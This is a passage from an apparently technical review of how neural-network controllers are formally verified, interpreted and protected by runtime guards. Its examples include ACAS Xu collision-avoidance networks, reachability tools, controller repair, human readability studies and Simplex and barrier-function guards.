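An auditor also has to trust the verifier. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run a network. A counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one computer but not on another.

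Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months under the direction of two researchers. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems with no recorded wrong answers. Checkable proofs would help here too, because auditors could rely on the result without reading the verifier's code.

### ACAS Xu, from a table to networks

Much of this research began with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that signals when an unmanned aircraft should turn away from an intruder. Its designers computed the best decision in each situation using dynamic programming, which works backwards from later outcomes, and stored the results in a large lookup table.

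To save space, researchers proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks. At four bytes per number, the networks take up about 2.3 megabytes, compared with an implied size of roughly 2 gigabytes for the table. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. The network uses the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds to calculate a score for each of five options: no turn, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The aircraft follows the option with the lowest score.

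The networks only approximate the table, so researchers had to check what they do between its entries. The Reluplex paper defined ten properties, four for all 45 networks and six for a single network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

These checks cover one piece of advice at a time. Bak and Tran set out to prove that the aircraft actually avoid each other, under the favourable assumptions described earlier and with both aircraft at constant speed. They worked backwards from the near-collisions:

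1. Divide all possible near-collisions, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and at the same altitude, into small groups by position, speed, heading and latest advice. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to points on a grid and run the networks on each point. Discard the states in which the networks would have given different advice.
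4. Repeat this until no states remain, which proves that the aircraft cannot reach that near-collision, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the encounter begins. In the second case, the networks with rounded inputs have a dangerous encounter.
5. Replay that encounter without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, use a finer grid and search again.

This method does not analyse the inside of a network, so it works for networks of any size or type. But the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs, which limits the method to controllers with few inputs.

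The proof failed because the original networks, without rounding, also had near-collisions. In many of these, the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast. In one case, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. An earlier turn might fix this. The case mentioned earlier, in which the networks turned an aircraft back into the intruder's path, is harder to justify.

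In a third case, the intruder was flying at only 390 feet per second (119 m/s), and the encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to +180°. These angles are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

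Random simulation found near-collisions more often when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude than when they were also closing vertically, averaging 17 in 1.5 million encounters. But even in 150 million same-altitude encounters, it found none in which the protected aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted case, in which the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies to networks with rounded inputs, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Engineers could build the rounding into the real controller, probably with a small loss of performance. The controller would have a finite list of cases to check, like the original table, but still take up little memory.

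The networks were an early prototype, so these failures do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. Designers also judge such systems by how much they reduce overall collision risk, and no system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft. In earlier simulations with imperfect sensors, aircraft using these networks had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a near-collision. But a low average can still include encounters in which the system itself causes the danger.

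### Why errors grow in the loop

Most tools for closed loops use reachability analysis, which moves sets of states forward through time, as verifiers do for decision trees. With a neural controller, the tool has to bound the network's commands over each set before it can calculate the next set.

The computed sets can grow even when the real ones shrink. Suppose a controller commands u = 0.05v every 0.1 s, as the small network does in the first box. The vehicle then loses 4% of its speed at each step. If it starts at 18 to 20 m/s, the actual range of possible speeds narrows from 2 m/s to 0.26 m/s over five seconds.

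A tool that stores only ranges records that the speed is 18 to 20 m/s and the command is 0.9 to 1.0, but not that the faster vehicle brakes harder. It must therefore allow for a vehicle that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 0.9, and another that travels at 18 m/s and brakes at 1.0. The computed speed range widens by 4% at each step, and after five seconds it is 14.2 m/s wide and includes negative speeds.

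Better tools keep formulas that connect the command to the state, which removes the error in this example. But they still have to add margins of error for the network's switching units and for nonlinear physics, and each margin enlarges the set for the next step. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps but takes more computing.

Sasaki and colleagues compared four such tools on 12 tasks. The controllers had at most 1,000 units in five hidden layers and at most 12 inputs, so they were far smaller than the largest networks that researchers analyse outside a control loop. The table gives results from three of the tools.

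| Task | Simulated time | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a car | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Flying a quadrotor to a set height | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | No proof |
| Steering a robot around an obstacle | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| The same, with robust training | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Approaching a spacecraft to dock | 40 s | No proof | No result | No proof |

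For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each direction. In the robot task, CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on whole sets of nearby states, about 180 times faster than the controller trained on single points.

The docking task requires the spacecraft to stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. The controller appeared stable in simulations, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of starting speeds. The tasks had not changed since 2025, and the four tools could solve almost exactly the same ones, though JuliaReach had become much faster on several.

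### Safety for unlimited time

A car journey lasts much longer than five seconds. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, starts from a control envelope instead of following sets of states through time. The envelope is a set of rules that define the allowed actions in each state, and the controller chooses among them. For car-following, the envelope always allows full braking. It allows zero acceleration relative to the car ahead, or other accelerations within the car's limits, only when the gap and speed meet certain conditions.

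Engineers first use a theorem prover to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for a trip of any length. They then only need to show that the network chooses an allowed action in every state from which the guarantee holds. This second step checks single outputs, so errors do not build up over time. Together, the two steps prove that the whole loop is safe.

The earlier condition for the braking task, that each command must lead from a safe state to another safe state, works in the same way. The small network fails this condition. At 18 m/s and a gap of 20.25 m, the vehicle needs full braking, but the network commands 0.9. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle needs 18.66 m to stop and has only 18.49 m left. The starting state lies inside the box for which the auditor proved a command of at least 0.85. That proof was correct, but the property was too weak to ensure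 safety.

The correct condition contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second method, Mosaic, approximates the condition with linear ones that an ordinary verifier can check. If the verifier returns a counterexample, Mosaic checks the region around it exactly to determine whether the failure is real or comes from the approximation. Mosaic can also list every unsafe region, which engineers can then target in further training.

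Besides the car-following network, Teuber and colleagues tested networks that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved the networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios, and in others they listed the regions where the networks fail. The other closed-loop tools they tested could not provide such guarantees because their approximation errors were too large.

VerSAILLE depends on an envelope already proved safe. Control theorists have worked out safe behaviour for car-following and some aircraft encounters, but many tasks have no such result. Where an envelope exists, engineers can also use it in a runtime guard.

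Engineers can also train a network to act as the certificate, in place of a formula like the one Verdier and Mazo's program searches for. One problem set in the 2026 competition uses such networks for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the controller, the equations of motion and the certificate into one large network. The verifier must prove that every certified state respects the safety limits and that the machine never leaves the certified states.

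### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A failed proof can show where a controller needs to change, but the last action before a crash is often the wrong one to fix. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s, 15 m from an obstacle, will hit it whatever the controller does, so the repair has to change an earlier action. Retraining the whole network may fix the fault but create new ones elsewhere.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method for repairing controllers that round their inputs. Rounding divides the state space into cells, and the controller has one action for each cell. ReachECO moves boxes of states forward in time until one might become unsafe, then tries other actions for that box. If none works, it goes back one decision and looks for two safe actions in a row, then three, and so on. Different repairs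 may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a combination that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original controller.

The controllers in the study learn through gradients, like ordinary networks, but engineers can convert them exactly into digital circuits. To repair a controller, they add a small circuit that corrects its output in the chosen cells and leaves its output in every other cell unchanged.

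On a car-following task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Given the states that inevitably lead to a crash, it took about two seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's actions. Given only that collisions are unsafe, it took 19 seconds, with full braking as the only alternative action. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

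For comparison, Kresse and colleagues repeatedly retrained ordinary ReLU networks on the failures that Teuber and colleagues' verifier found. This also led to a proof, but took about 1,760 seconds on average and changed 48% of the actions. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of controller started with different faults.

ReachECO also repaired controllers for the spacecraft docking problem, changing less than 0.001% of the cells in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour. This does not solve the competition's docking task, which uses a conventional network as its controller.

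In another task, a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not rule out an accident after three steps. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The test runs had rarely entered some of the repaired regions, so the original controller may have had rare faults there, or the verifier's estimates may have been too loose. The repaired controller is provably safe either way, but the failed proof is not evidence that the original was dangerous. All the tasks had few state variables, and searching through many possible actions over many steps quickly became too slow.

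Language models can make repairs too, at least in very small problems. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two models write all the numbers in a network directly, without training it. The inputs were whole numbers, so a pair of ReLUs could act as an exact test:

ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. The language model could therefore plan a controller as rules and translate them into a network. A separate program examined every state that the controller could reach and calculated the probability that it met the requirement. If the result was too low, the language model received it as feedback and edited the network.

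In all 18 runs on three simple tasks, the first version reached the highest possible probability. Six further runs had a more complicated requirement to keep a fuel reserve, and all eventually produced a network that met it. One of these runs showed that a controller can become less safe while imitating good decisions more accurately. The language model edited the network to agree more closely with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the edited network no longer met the safety requirement, and the model fixed this only after receiving feedback from the checker.

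### Cameras and missing specifications

The closed-loop proofs above assume that the controller receives quantities such as distance and speed. A camera-based controller receives thousands of pixel values, and it is hard to describe the set of images a real camera might produce in rain or low sun.

In one set of problems in the 2026 competition, the verifier must prove that a network still recognises the same object when an indoor robot's camera moves very slightly. Examples are a rotation of 0.00025 degrees and a shift of 0.01 mm forwards or backwards, a distance that a robot travelling at 1 m/s covers in 10 microseconds.

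Researchers can cover larger movements by replacing the camera with a network that generates images. In a task where the controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway, the generator receives the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs, so it can check whole ranges of positions. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes glare or a dirty lens if the generator was never trained to produce them.

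For many vision tasks, nobody can write the specification. For example, no known formula over pixel values defines exactly which images contain a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually prove robustness to small pixel changes instead. Robustness doesn't guarantee correct detection, because a network that misses a pedestrian in a photograph and in every slightly altered copy is still robust around that photograph.

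Researchers can avoid this problem by counting only images that people have labelled and that the network classifies correctly. Ladner and colleagues give such results for some of the best provably robust networks, which sort small images into ten categories such as cars and birds. One network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 0.8% of the brightness range. Training a network with the same basic design to tolerate changes of 3.1% lowered accuracy to 57.2%, with proofs for 35.5%. These proofs cover only small changes to labelled images.

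Engineers can still specify that the whole car must keep its distance from every object, as Seshia and colleagues recommend. But to prove this for a car that relies on a camera, engineers need to know which objects the vision network might miss and under what conditions. For now, they can only estimate that by testing.

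## Whether people can follow a controller's reasoning

When nobody can write a specification for a controller, an auditor has to judge it by testing it and reading it. Researchers often assume that people can read rules but not networks, and they rarely check. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers claiming that people can understand rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone other than its own authors.

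### Explaining a crash and predicting one

An investigator who wants to explain one decision after a crash does not need to understand the whole controller. If the machine recorded its inputs, the investigator can follow them through a decision tree. With a neural network, the investigator can rerun the same version on the recorded inputs and then change them to see, for example, whether the network would have braked if the speed had been lower.

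Someone who approves a machine before use has to predict decisions it has not yet made. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a definition of transparency that includes "the understandability and predictability of the system". It also warns that training people to keep an accurate understanding of systems will become harder as those systems learn and change.

A controller can be easy to explain and still hard to predict. After the four-rule fuzzy controller hits the obstacle, anyone can recompute its brake command at each moment and see that it was too weak, but few people would foresee the crash from reading the rules. Even a person who predicts each action correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get 20 actions in a row right only 36% of the time.

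### Readable models or explanations afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that engineers should build models people can understand, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them later. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user may not know when.

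The second model can also reach the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica imitated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The power-grid tree can likewise match its teacher's answers for different reasons, so it may not explain how the teacher reached them.

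Rudin also disputes that opaque models are necessary. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and understanding the results helped the team correct the data. A model with three rules predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

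This part of Rudin's argument is weaker for controllers, because Rudin's examples are single predictions, whereas a controller's errors change the states it encounters next. On the simulated walking robot, the distilled tree scored less than half as much as its teacher. But Rudin's objections to treating an imitation as an explanation apply fully to controllers.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questions whether any type of model is inherently readable. One of his tests is whether a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A long rule list or a deep tree can fail this test while a compact network passes. Lipton also considers whether each part of a model has an intuitive meaning, which requires inputs that people understand. Even a tree with only three leaves would fail this second test if it used an input labelled only "feature 17".

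Rudin's and Lipton's positions are largely compatible. Rudin accepts that readability depends on the field and recommends models with few parts, since people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. It is still an open question whether a controller that small can perform its task. Lipton is more open to explanations given after the fact. He points out that people explain their own decisions this way, and that these explanations can be useful even though nobody can follow the workings of their brains.

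### Measuring readability

The simplest measures count a controller's parts. For a tree, the number of leaves indicates how much there is to read, and the depth is the largest number of tests a reader must follow to find one action. For a fuzzy controller, the corresponding measures are the total number of rules and the number that fire at once. The table assumes that fuzzy sets overlap only with their neighbours, so at most two sets per input apply at any time.

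| Controller | Total size | Most work for one action |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree, ten tests deep | 1,024 leaves | 10 comparisons |
| Fuzzy controller, 2 inputs with 7 sets each | 49 rules | 4 rules |
| Fuzzy hierarchy, 10 inputs with 3 sets each | 81 rules | 36 rules |
| Single fuzzy system, same 10 inputs | 59,049 rules | 1,024 rules |
| Car-following network | 12,700 numbers | 12,500 multiplications |

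At five seconds per step, a person could find the tree's action in under a minute but would need about 85 minutes to read all its tests. Working through the car-following network once would take about 17 hours. These estimates don't measure whether the parts mean anything. A hierarchy has fewer rules, but its reader must also understand the intermediate values.

Kohler and colleagues measured computing time and file size, which correspond to the two columns of the table. To compare different types fairly, they first rewrote every controller as a plain sequence of Python operations. Without this step, controllers of the same type got almost the same measurements even when their sizes differed greatly. After it, trees took less time per action than networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This supports Lipton's point that the answer depends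 on which kind of reading matters. Among the good controllers, the number of inputs was by far the best predictor of computing time, so a task with many inputs may be hard to handle with a readable controller of any type.

Asking people to predict what the controller will do is a more direct measure, but there is no standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and also asked how the formula behaved as one variable moved through a range. The second kind of question is closer to an auditor's task. The difficulty of a test also depends on the wrong answers it offers. In *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people chose between the controller's real steering angle and a random angle in the opposite direction, or said they were unsure. Someone who guessed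 every time would be right about half the time, and a correct answer shows only that the person knew which way the car would turn.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) count one type of model as more interpretable than another if a computer can more easily answer questions about the first type's decisions. Their comparison involves no human participants, and it covers models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

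Suppose a controller brakes if the obstacle is near and either the car is fast or the road is wet. It also receives a fourth input, whether it is night, but ignores it. On a dry night, with a fast car near the obstacle, it brakes. An investigator could ask:

- **What is the smallest change that would alter the decision?** Changing one input is enough, because a slow car on a dry road would not brake.
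- **What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision?** "Near" and "fast" guarantee braking whatever the other two inputs are.
- **How often would it brake if only "near" were known?** The other three inputs have eight combinations, and the controller brakes in six of them.

The table shows how difficult these questions are in general. "Easy" means that some method can answer the question in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. Researchers know of no such method for the other entries and doubt that one exists. The middle column covers models that add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

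| Question | Decision diagrams, including trees | Weighted sums | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Counting | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

For a decision tree, a program can find the smallest input change that would alter the controller's action by visiting every leaf with a different action and counting how many inputs would have to change to reach it. For a neural network, finding the smallest change may require solving a logic puzzle, because a network can encode one. Even for a tree, finding the smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the action can mean searching a huge number of combinations.

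These theorems support the common belief that trees are easier to explain than networks, but they compare whole types of model as the models grow, so they do not show that a particular tree with 1,000 leaves is easier to explain than a particular network with ten units. Barceló and colleagues also proved a result suggesting that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones. They do not claim that interpretability should be defined by how hard explanations are to compute. Their questions all concern individual decisions, and *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to compare explaining one decision with understanding a whole model.

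### Pruning a tree until someone can read it

If a decision tree is too large to follow, engineers can try to shrink it. Some reductions don't change the controller's behaviour. For example, a program can merge two neighbouring leaves that give the same action.

Ringer and Tokic developed a method for shrinking a controller's tree. It runs the controller, counts how often each part of the tree is used, and removes the least-used parts in batches. After each batch, it runs the controller again and measures the average reward. If the reward has fallen too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing half of it. It records every accepted cut with its measured effect, so an auditor can see how the small tree came from the large one.

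The table shows some of the steps for a lunar lander with continuously adjustable engines. A score of 200 counts as solving the task, and the neural teacher scored about 262.

| Leaves | Average score | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 96 |
| 654 | 219 | 126 |
| 126 | 164 | 150 |
| 116 | 138 | 164 |
| 32 | 206 | 91 |
| 31 | 168 | 157 |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the full tree's score with 3% of its leaves. But the score fell well below 200 at intermediate sizes before recovering, and pruning from 32 leaves to 31 lowered it to 168. The spreads are so large that the good result at 32 leaves may be partly luck, and an engineer who chose that tree would need to test it again on new landings. On most of the tasks, pruning past a certain point made the reward fall sharply.

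Average reward is also a poor guide to which parts are safe to remove. Suppose a branch prevents a crash in one run out of 10,000, and a crash deducts 1,000 points. Removing the branch lowers the average by only 0.1 points, too little to notice in a score of 237. Ringer and Tokic check the reward because they recognise that some rarely used parts are essential, but this check can detect only losses large enough to change the average noticeably. Pruning can therefore make a tree easier to read by removing its response to a rare emergency, so someone would have to verify the smaller tree again.

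Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by the number of leaves. They note that a larger tree with clear tests may be easier to read than a smaller one and call for studies with people.

### When people try to follow the rules

In an early study, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people tried to work out what three pole-balancing controllers would do in five states. They finished faster with the decision tree and the rule list than with the neural network, and rated them more usable and interpretable. The researchers had simplified the network to make its arithmetic easier. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The study reports ratings and times but not how many answers were correct.

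*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) measured how accurately and quickly 34 participants could calculate the acceleration and lane-change commands of simulated driving controllers. Each participant worked through three sets of inputs using a decision tree, a written description of the tree's rules, and a neural network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and faster with either the tree or the description than with the network. They did not improve with practice. They were most accurate and fastest on the first set, perhaps because they tired or because the first questions were easier.

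This is good evidence that people can work out a single action more easily from a small tree than from a network. However, the participants were doing arithmetic with the inputs in front of them. In one of the paper's trees, for a lunar lander, a leaf sets the side engines to 9.8 times the lander's angle minus 0.5. A person can calculate that number without knowing whether the lander will come down safely. The paper acknowledges that such outputs may mean little to users.

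In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 online participants watched short videos of a simulated car on a highway and predicted what it would do next. They answered four questions without help, then four more with an explanation in one of four forms: a decision tree, a program, ordinary text or simplified text. People given the tree answered about 1.1 to 1.3 more of the last four questions correctly than people given either kind of text.

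But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. People can therefore prefer an explanation that helps them less, so studies based only on ratings are hard to trust. The best form also depended on the reader, since people with little computing experience scored better on prediction with simplified text than with trees or programs. The study did not include a neural network, so it compared only ways of presenting rules.

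Siu and colleagues gave people a task closer to approving a machine before use. Their 62 participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of formal rules for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow the rules at all. The rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and participants earned more for correct answers.

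Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed the team to lose. Rewriting the rules as indented English or as a tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

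The 45% does not measure how well people read controllers, because these rules limited what a machine may do and did not choose its actions. The result is still a reason for caution about approving a controller by reading its rules. A reviewer has to look for bad outcomes among all the paths the rules allow, rather than follow the single path that leads to one action. People missed many bad outcomes even in a small game with opponents that never moved.

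Readable rules may help designers more than outsiders. *An Investigation into the Impact of System Transparency on Work Flows* (Ernest, Kunkel and Arnett, 2020) examines how transparency affects work with fuzzy trees. In the StarCraft project, transparency helped the designers trace a wrong healing priority to a single rule and correct it. But they had named every branch themselves, and a formal checker had already found the failing case. An outside auditor with only the 150 rules would have a harder job.

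### A driving network with 19 neurons

Some researchers have tried to make networks small enough to inspect. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) used a small network to park a wheeled robot and plotted each neuron's activity along the route. Certain neurons became active during left turns. The plots helped relate individual neurons to the robot's movements, but a neuron active during a turn may cause it or merely respond to it.

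Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues applied the idea to driving in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020). Their controller uses 19 control neurons and 253 connections to compute steering commands from 32 input features. Grosu says in *Neural circuit policies* that it was more robust and easier to interpret than networks many times larger. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani says the researchers could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that the network focused on the edge of the road and the horizon.

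A person can inspect 19 neurons one by one. But a separate part of the system extracts the 32 features from the camera image, so an auditor who understood all 19 neurons would still need to know what each feature represents and when the extraction fails. Identifying a cell's role in a past decision is also easier than predicting the next decision, and only a test with people can show whether they can do it.

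### Maps of where a network looks

People often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to support claims about which parts the network uses. In Rudin's example, a network classifies a photograph of a dog, and the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph affect the output, but not how the network uses them.

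The same problem would arise in a car. A map could highlight a pedestrian whether the network brakes for pedestrians or mistakes this one for a signpost. Rudin adds that researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which can make both the map and the network look better than they are. A map can still help an investigator by showing that the network ignored part of the image.

### Reading a plan inside a network

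A more promising method is to look inside the network for information about its future actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a planning program.

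They guessed that the network might represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". To test the guess, the researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict these values from the network's internal activity. The network has 32 numbers for each square in each layer, so a probe with one weight per number for each of the five values has only 160 weights and is unlikely to compute a plan by itself.

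The probes predicted the future moves far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the results as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive steps of computation, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one case the network replaced a short route that would not work with a longer one.

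A probe could find information that the network never used. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity to represent a different plan, which steered its behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map or a plot of active neurons because it tests cause and effect. It also concerns actions the network has not yet taken, which an auditor needs to know about before the network is used.

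So far the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle with no chance events, where the network's internal numbers line up with the squares of the board. A drone in gusty wind has no such grid, so researchers would first have to guess which facts its controller represents. Even in Sokoban, the plans often contained flaws, such as a missing arrow in an otherwise complete path. The network also revised its plans, so a plan read early in a run may not be the one it carries out. In one example, it chose a different target for a box.

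## Runtime guards around a neural controller

A runtime guard is a small component that checks each command from a neural controller before the machine carries it out, replacing dangerous commands and letting the rest through. It works even when nobody can predict what the controller will do. The network can be as large as the task requires, because only the guard needs a proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the emerging dominant way of enforcing safety in real autonomous systems.

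### The Simplex design

The oldest common design, Simplex, began as a way to test new controllers safely on dangerous machines. It combines a complex main controller, a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. The backup can be much less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Simplex designs do not require the two controllers to do the same job.

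For the braking task, the backup can simply brake fully. The monitor looks one control step ahead. If the main controller coasts for 0.1 s, the gap shrinks to d − 0.1v and the speed stays the same. The remaining gap must be at least the stopping distance, v²/16, so the monitor overrides the main controller when

d − 0.1v < v²/16.

If the brakes respond τ seconds after the command, the vehicle travels another τv metres before it slows down. The condition becomes

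d − 0.1v < v²/16 + τv.

| Speed | Override below, no delay | Override below, 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7.25 m | 9.25 m |
| 20 m/s | 27 m | 31 m |
| 30 m/s | 59.25 m | 65.25 m |

The controller in an earlier example did nothing until the gap fell to 30 m, and the vehicle hit the obstacle at 74 km/h. With the same controller, this guard and no delay, the vehicle coasts from 100 m to 58 m, where the guard starts braking, and stops 1.75 m short of the obstacle.

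With this guard, every step from a safe state leads to another safe state, whatever the neural controller commands. Engineers can therefore retrain the controller without repeating the safety proof.

The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. If this happens as soon as the danger passes, the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers. This switching, called chattering, can wear out parts and jolt passengers. A "latched" guard avoids it by keeping control until a separate condition is met, such as the vehicle coming to a stop.

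The guard must also keep working when the network's software crashes or responds late. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) ran the network and the guard on one chip but in two isolated virtual machines, so that a fault or cyberattack on the network's side could not easily reach the guard. They tested the design on a pendulum with a rotating arm and on a small rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate a set of states from which the backup controller was sure to recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so its guard enforced limits such as a minimum distance from obstacles. In both cases, the backup prevented failures that the network would have caused.

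### Shields

A shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. Suppose a network scores five brake commands: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At 30 m/s and a gap of 58 m, the first two would lead to an unsafe state, so the shield removes them and the network picks the highest-scoring command from the other three. It might brake at 0.5, whereas the Simplex guard would have braked fully. The shield always allows full braking in a safe state, so at least one command remains.

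Engineers can also use a shield during training, which lets a real robot learn by trial and error without wrecking itself. The usual alternative is to penalize unsafe actions in the reward, but Hobbs and colleagues note that the penalty is hard to size and does not guarantee safety once the robot is in use. Researchers have not settled how best to include a guard in training. For instance, a network that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself.

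### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a guard intervene gradually. It is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or more in every safe state and negative outside. For braking, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/16. The guard allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe region, h is zero and may not fall at all. If h starts at 10 m and α is 1 per second, at least 3.7 m remains after one second and 1.4 m after two, and h never becomes negative. The guarantee lasts for unlimited time, but it requires a correct model and, in every safe state, at least one available command that satisfies the inequality.

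In the braking task, h changes at the rate −v(1 − u), so the inequality becomes

u ≥ 1 − αh/v.

The guard applies this minimum command or the network's command, whichever is larger. The table shows its effect on a vehicle travelling at 30 m/s.

| α (per second) | Gap at which the guard starts to brake | Minimum command at 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 m | 0.88 |
| 2 | 71 m | 0.75 |
| 5 | 62 m | 0.38 |
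| 10 | 59 m | 0 |

A low α gives a smoother ride but takes control away from the network much earlier. If the controller acts every 0.1 s, α can be at most 10, because a higher value could let the vehicle use more than its spare distance in one step.

For a machine with several motors or control surfaces, the guard searches for the safe command closest to the network's output. The Robotarium, a laboratory where people can remotely run their own code on small wheeled robots, uses this method to prevent collisions. Its operators treat each user's program as a black box because checking every program in advance would take too long.

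### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The guard with the strongest record in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots from flying into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Auto GCAS entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g.

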